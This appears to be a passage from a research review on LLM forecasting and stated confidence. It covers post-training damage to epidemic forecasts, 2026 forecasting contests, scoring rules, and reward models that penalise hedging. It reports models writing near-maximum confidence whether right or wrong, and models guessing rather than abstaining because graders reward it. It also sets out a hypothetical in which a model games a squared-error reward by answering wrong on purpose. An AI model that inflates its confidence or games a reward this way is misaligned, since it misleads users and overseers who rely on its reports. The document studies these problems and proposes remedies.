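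Unlabelled numbers are also a hard test, because they don't show that an epidemic will run out of people to infect. Giving models the country and start date of COVID-19 data raised ρ from −0.49 to +0.39. Adding one sentence that identified the numbers as data on a communicable disease raised the measles result at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. But naming the country didn't help with hyperinflation, even though models could nearly always describe the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s might end with a currency reform, then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

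### Base and post-trained Llama models

All the models in that ranking were post-trained, so the correlations can't separate post-training from size or other differences. To isolate the effect of post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four models forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series. The table shows the results for forecasts 210 steps ahead.

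| Series and model size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, post-trained | Series where post-training raised CRPS at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight lines, 70B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Straight lines, 405B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

The percentages in the last column compare each post-trained model with the base model of the same size, so they don't measure how much worse the 405B models were than the 70B ones. The post-trained model's CRPS was at least ten times the base model's on 41 of the 100 epidemics at 70B and on 63 at 405B. Size had an effect without any post-training, since the base models' median CRPS rose from 190 at 70B to 680 at 405B.

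Post-training barely changed the 70B model's typical forecast but made a large minority of its forecasts much worse. It made the 405B model's typical forecast about 34 times worse. Forecasts also worsened more at longer horizons. At 16 steps, post-training did not make forecasts ten times worse for any epidemic, but at 90 steps it did for 27% of epidemics with the 70B model and 51% with the 405B model.

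This is good evidence that post-training can harm forecasts of this kind, but it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. The paper's tables label the effect "RLHF", although the comparison measures the combined effect of instruction tuning, preference training, safety training and everything else Meta did to the base models. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

The researchers also used an unusual prompt format. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave every model a plain list of past numbers, had it continue the list ten times, and treated the ten continuations as the forecast distribution. Instruction-tuned models normally work in a chat format and might forecast better there. The post-trained models did well on the straight lines, so a general inability to continue lists of numbers can't explain the damage. But those lines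 never dropped, so this control doesn't show whether the damage requires accelerating growth, a sudden stop or both.

Mode-seeking could explain the result. Suppose at some point in the series, the base model gives a downturn a probability of 20% and the post-trained model gives it 8%. The researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so the downturn could appear in the base model's continuations but never in the post-trained model's. The paper doesn't report how much the ten continuations differed, so it isn't clear whether post-training removed continuations in which growth stops or made growth steeper in every continuation.

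### The 2026 forecasting contests

Post-trained models do much better in contests about real events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup open to people and AI systems. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes led the summer cup on 20 August with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. AFP reported in October that AI systems took the top two places and that none had won the cup before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

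Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the bot team's average score from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
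|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

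A third comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models nearly tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on this benchmark.

These results show that post-training doesn't prevent good forecasting. They don't show that it helps, because the leading bots are not compared with matching versions built on base models. The bots also typically search the news and combine several forecasts, rather than querying a model once.

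Metaculus also asks for distributions on numeric questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, the bot team scored 3.5 points above the professionals on these questions and 2.5 points below them on yes/no questions. This does not necessarily contradict the results on epidemics. There were only 27 numeric questions, typically about things like petrol prices and car deliveries. The questions also have upper and lower bounds, and the website rejects forecasts that put almost no probability between them, so a bot that predicts a number millions of times too high may never receive a score for it.

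### Written probabilities and averaging

The forecasting bots can do well on yes/no questions because they write a probability instead of answering yes or no. A model can state odds that it can't reproduce when sampling, as GPT-4o did with the 70/30 split.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee that the probabilities a model states are right. A base model could predict text perfectly and still write overconfident forecasts, if the people who wrote its training text did. Readers raised this point in response to *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023), which collected probabilities from the post-trained GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time, and those it gave 80% happened 60% to 75% of the time. The test was crude, since GPT-4 got no news and many questions were about strangers' personal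 lives, but a good forecaster would have stayed closer to 50% on those questions.

Averaging several runs can reduce this kind of error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two runs give it 50% and 90%. Each run has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while their average, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. In general, averaging improves the Brier score by the variance of the forecasts. It doesn't help if every run makes the same mistake, and adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten's −0.26.

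### Training on questions with known outcomes

A developer can also train a model on past events to forecast better. The model sees a question and the news available at the time, writes its reasoning and a probability, and receives a reward based on what happened. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The reward was the negative Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

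That wasn't enough to prevent overconfidence. After subtracting the average reward for a question's forecasts, standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division changes what the model learns. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 0% and 10%:

- If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast wins by 0.01.
- If it happens, the 10% forecast wins by 0.19.

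The 10% forecast scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But with two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. The 0% forecast scores better 90% of the time, so training pushes the model towards that extreme, even though the original scoring rule is proper.

The experiments fit this explanation. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Removing the division also made some answers mix Chinese and English or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text.

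The researchers then trained models on the original 10,000 questions and another 100,000 generated ones, and tested them on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax is another algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before forecasting training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
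| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model became better calibrated than o1 and at least as accurate, but the market was still much better than either. A single ReMax run trained on only the 10,000 questions scored 0.199, so the improvement to 0.190 could come from the extra questions, from averaging the seven runs, or from both.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 news questions with five scoring rules, again without dividing by the standard deviation. They tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

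| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before forecasting training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), most sensitive at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), most sensitive near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rules are proper, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. One likely reason is that most of the events didn't happen, and this rule gives little reward for moving a forecast from, say, 15% to 5%. The differences between the other rules are small, and the main comparison used only one training run per rule.

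The starting model was already post-trained, so the study shows that further training can repair its calibration, but not whether the repaired calibration matches or exceeds the base model's.

The gains may also be partly specific to these questions. AUROC, which measures how well forecasts rank events by likelihood, rose only slightly, so much of the improvement came from better calibration. In the training set, 73% of questions resolved as "no", and the trained models gave more low probabilities. A model could get some of this benefit just by learning that such questions usually resolve as "no", which would help less on a set with a different balance. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also warns that resolved questions can appear in pretraining data, so a model may have already seen the answers.

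Training a model to forecast doesn't always make the confidence it writes well calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had reinforcement learning for forecasting and found that it was still overconfident at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 2. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activations whether its forecast was right. The probes were much better calibrated than the confidence the model wrote. The activations therefore still contained some of the information needed for a calibrated forecast, although extracting it requires access to them and a set of questions with known outcomes.

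### Which forecasts are affected

There is little reason to avoid post-trained models for yes/no questions about current events. The best systems built on them roughly match professional forecasters, and developers can improve poor calibration by training on resolved questions, provided the algorithm preserves the size of each error. Post-trained models also seem fairly safe to use for short-range forecasts and for quantities that change steadily.

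The greatest risk is in long-range forecasts of quantities whose growth is accelerating but may suddenly stop, as in epidemics, asset bubbles and hyperinflation. Good results on yes/no questions don't show that a model can forecast these quantities. Training on yes/no questions may not fix the problem either. If the question is whether there will be more than 100 cases, a model that puts 40% of its probability on 2,000 cases gets the same score as one that puts that 40% on 150. A developer could instead use CRPS as the reward, which scores the whole distribution, but neither study of training on resolved questions tried this.

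Until someone does, a forecaster should tell the model what the numbers measure and set realistic limits, such as the population that could catch a disease. Limits would remove the most absurd forecasts but wouldn't fix the rest. The simulated epidemics had populations of up to one million, so the post-trained 405B model's median error of 23,000 daily infections is well within that limit.

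## How confident models say they are

Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers get this probability from a model in three ways. They read the probabilities the model computes for the tokens of its answer, ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, or ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely".

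For the same answer, the probability of its tokens, how often the model reaches it across repeated attempts, and the confidence the model states can differ widely. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer out, the probability of those tokens is close to 100%. In ten more attempts, it might settle on that answer only six times, and it might write "95% confident" every time.

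Matta and colleagues compared three such measures on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, using 1,500 questions from SimpleQA. Agreement among 16 samples had a calibration error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.83. The other two measures were the percentage the model wrote and the probability it assigned to the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. Both had calibration errors of at least 0.70 and AUROCs below 0.60. Its written percentages for different answers to the same question added up to about 600% on average, although only one could be right. The model rated each answer separately, so it never had to divide 100% among them.

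### What an honest report would be

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Matta and colleagues explain it through betting. A model with a credence of 70% in an answer should treat 70 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right. This credence is separate from how often the model gives that answer, which depends on the random draw of tokens. The two numbers match only if the model samples answers in proportion to its credences, which most work on sampling implicitly assumes.

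For a base model, log loss gives some support to the assumption that answer frequency reflects confidence. Training with a reward for correctness removes that support, because the model then earns the most reward on average by always giving its most likely answer, however unsure it is. Answer frequency can still be informative after such training, as it was for the Qwen model, but the reward doesn't guarantee this. Even the Qwen model's frequencies didn't behave like coherent credences. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a two-step question, which makes the question easier, agreement among its answers fell in 31% of cases.

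To report its confidence honestly, a post-trained model therefore has to estimate the chance that its answer is true, not how often it gives that answer. There are two views on whether written confidence can be such an estimate. One is that post-training changes what a model writes but leaves a belief-like probability inside it, which a good prompt can bring out. The other is that training shapes the written number as it shapes any other text, so the number drifts towards whatever raters and graders reward.

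Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, current experiments may not measure those credences correctly.

### Written confidence after RLHF

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known result in favour of asking a model how confident it is. They tested five post-trained chat models on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions, and reported that written confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Companies often didn't publish token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. Their comparison is therefore between written confidence and answer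 frequency. The table shows the ECE for two of the models.

| Model and questions | Answer frequency | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

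Asking for one guess and a percentage improved GPT-4's calibration on all three question sets but worsened Claude 1's on two of them. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped more on the harder questions, perhaps because the model has to assign some probability to other answers.

Better calibration didn't always make a model's stated confidence more useful for spotting mistakes. On TriviaQA, using written confidence cut Llama 2 70B Chat's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.151 to 0.071, but it also lowered a measure of the model's accuracy on the answers it was most confident about, from 0.865 to 0.793.

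The finding has not held up well on small open models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, published in August 2026, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. Tuning worsened the calibration of the models' answer probabilities in all nine comparisons. It improved the calibration of written confidence in six, but written confidence was never better calibrated than the answer probabilities.

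| Test | Accuracy, base → tuned | Written confidence, base → tuned | ECE of written confidence, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.166 → 0.237 |

The base model's stated confidence was far too low, and the tuned model's was too high. ECE improved where the tuned model's overconfidence was smaller than the base model's underconfidence. The tuned model's average stated confidence stayed at 90% to 92% whether it got 82% or 68% of the questions right, so it seems to have written high numbers regardless of how sure it was.

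In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six pairs of base and tuned models for their confidence in each of the four options of MMLU questions. When the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, the expected calibration error averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their chat format. The tuned model had the higher error in every pair. Since only a quarter of the options are right, a model that wrote 85% for all of them would have an error of 0.60. Asking about the wrong options as well exposes a general tendency to write high numbers, which a test of only the model's chosen answers can miss.

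### Raters and reward models penalise doubt

Preference training rewards models for writing this way. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model on answers with different wording. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with confident phrases scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86. The human preference data used to train the reward model had a milder form of this bias. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. The raters were penalising doubt without rewarding certainty, since confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

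However, readers treat plain statements much like confident ones. In a trivia game in the same study, players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers.

Confident mistakes also had a lasting effect. In one version of the game, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and well calibrated in the last 30, but players made the right decision in only 86% of those last rounds. When the AI instead hedged needlessly on correct answers in the early rounds, players made the right decision in 98% of the last 30. Each version had only 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

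Reward models show the same bias when confidence is expressed as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the answers with high scores, even when raters had rejected those answers. Language models trained with RLHF or DPO also mostly rated their own confidence near the top of the scale, while the SFT models they started from gave more varied ratings.

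The problem persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, including one at the top of a public leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, though a fair grader should do the opposite, because a hedge at least warns the reader. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

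One remedy is to remove the direction in a reward model's activations that separates hedged answers from unhedged ones. After this change, the reward models scored unhedged answers higher on questions where they could already identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

Leng and colleagues change the training instead. One of their methods compares an answer's reward r, scored without its stated confidence, with the recent average a. If the model states a confidence s between 0 and 1, it receives:

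r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

With an average of 0.5, an answer that scores 1 receives a reward of 1.5 if the model states 100% confidence and 0.5 if it states 0%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.5 at 100% and 0.5 at 0%. The model therefore benefits from stating high confidence only when its answer is better than average. Both this method and a second one, which retrains the reward model, gave lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF with comparable accuracy. But the reward changes linearly with the stated confidence, so the best number to state is always 0% or 100%, and the model has no incentive to state a value in between, such as 70%.

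### How grading rewards a guess

Automatic graders don't favor confident wording, but they can also discourage models from expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply stated its date without qualification, although the variation between replies showed the model's uncertainty.

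Any calibrated base model should make some of these mistakes. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the text would let it infer them. Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual grading discourages that.

If "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, a model with only a 10% chance of being right should still guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who selects models by these scores will choose one that always guesses over an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

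The researchers propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points per mistake, where t is a stated confidence threshold. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

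Asking the same question at several thresholds would also give a rough estimate of the model's confidence, without relying on a number it writes. If the model answers at 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its behavior is consistent with a confidence between the two.

### Whether a belief survives inside

Several studies have looked for a probability in the model's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the model stores a representation of its confidence next to the answer and retrieves it when it states its confidence as a number. Blocking parts of the model's attention ruled out the possibility that it computes the number only when asked. The stored representation also reflected more than token probabilities. These results are good evidence that stated confidence has a source inside the model, but they don't show that the source is accurate.

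*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence is only a moderately accurate report of its internal confidence. Simple probes of Gemma 3 27B's activations, taken just before it answered, explained 39% of the variation in its written confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. Each measure contained information that the other lacked. But the activations only weakly predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59), so even a report that matched them exactly would be a poor guide to correctness.

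Models also seem unreliable at turning their internal signal into a written number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a study by Miao and Ungar in which calibration and written confidence lay along unrelated directions in a model's activations. The same paper reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters write near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, probes were much better calibrated than the model's written confidence.

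Written confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the model gave a percentage and 27 points higher when it used a phrase. The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

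This seems to count against the view that the number reflects a belief about the answer, since the answer was the same both times. But the number may still reflect such a belief. If a model is usually right, the fact that it seems to have chosen an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct, and the model had no way to tell that the researchers had chosen this one.

The researchers reduced expected calibration error (ECE) without retraining by moving the model's answer to the user's turn before asking for a confidence. But three quarters of the answers they tested were wrong, so almost anything that made an overconfident model state lower confidence would have reduced ECE. The reduction doesn't show that the stated confidences became a better guide to which answers were right.

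Overall, the evidence favours a weak version of the belief view. Models have some information about whether they are right and use it when they write a confidence number, but training largely determines how much of it the number reflects. If so, rewarding models for accurate confidence numbers should make those numbers more accurate.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested such a reward. The model reasons, gives an answer, and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of q. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is:

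p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, stating a confidence of q = 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.32 for q = 0.8 and 0.20 for q = 1. The average reward is always highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is essential because a model, unlike a forecaster, can affect the outcome it is scored on. With the squared error alone, a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 would get a perfect score of 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right and q = 0.6 would average −0.24. With log loss, the deliberately wrong answer would still win even if the correctness term were included, because it would score 0 while the other answer would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The paper proves that the method works with any proper scoring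 rule whose penalties are suitably bounded.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions had no certain answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six unfamiliar sets | ECE on six unfamiliar sets |
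|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE almost exactly equal to its error rate, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The reward ignored confidence, so a bias towards confident wording can't explain the result. The base model's written confidence was already much too high, and the apparent improvement on HotpotQA came from getting more answers right.

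The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and raised AUROC to 0.69, so the model wasn't just reporting its average accuracy each time. On unfamiliar questions, the reward roughly halved the base model's calibration error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still high. On some of these question sets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%.

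Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. The trained model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning. Telling the correctness-only model to reason about uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. Using the calibration reward instead of the correctness reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. First training the model to imitate written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

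These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, but they show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make written confidence worse, and that a developer can change the reward without losing much accuracy.

### Current models and what developers report

Stated confidence seems to be more informative in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. The other models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model whose numbers are all 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1. On a task with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence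 grew as the questions got harder.

More recent tests show large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a random guesser with calibrated confidence. Scores generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models weren't always better, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

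An audit of question-answering agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, while its answers were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

Users have to rely on outside tests like these because developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine model families, including the 2026 reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, developers reported results on dozens of benchmarks but not calibration, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in 2023. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases, and it didn't cover how often the models abstain. Reporting calibration would take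 little extra work on tests with clear right answers, because the developer already knows which answers are correct and only needs to ask the model for a confidence with each one.
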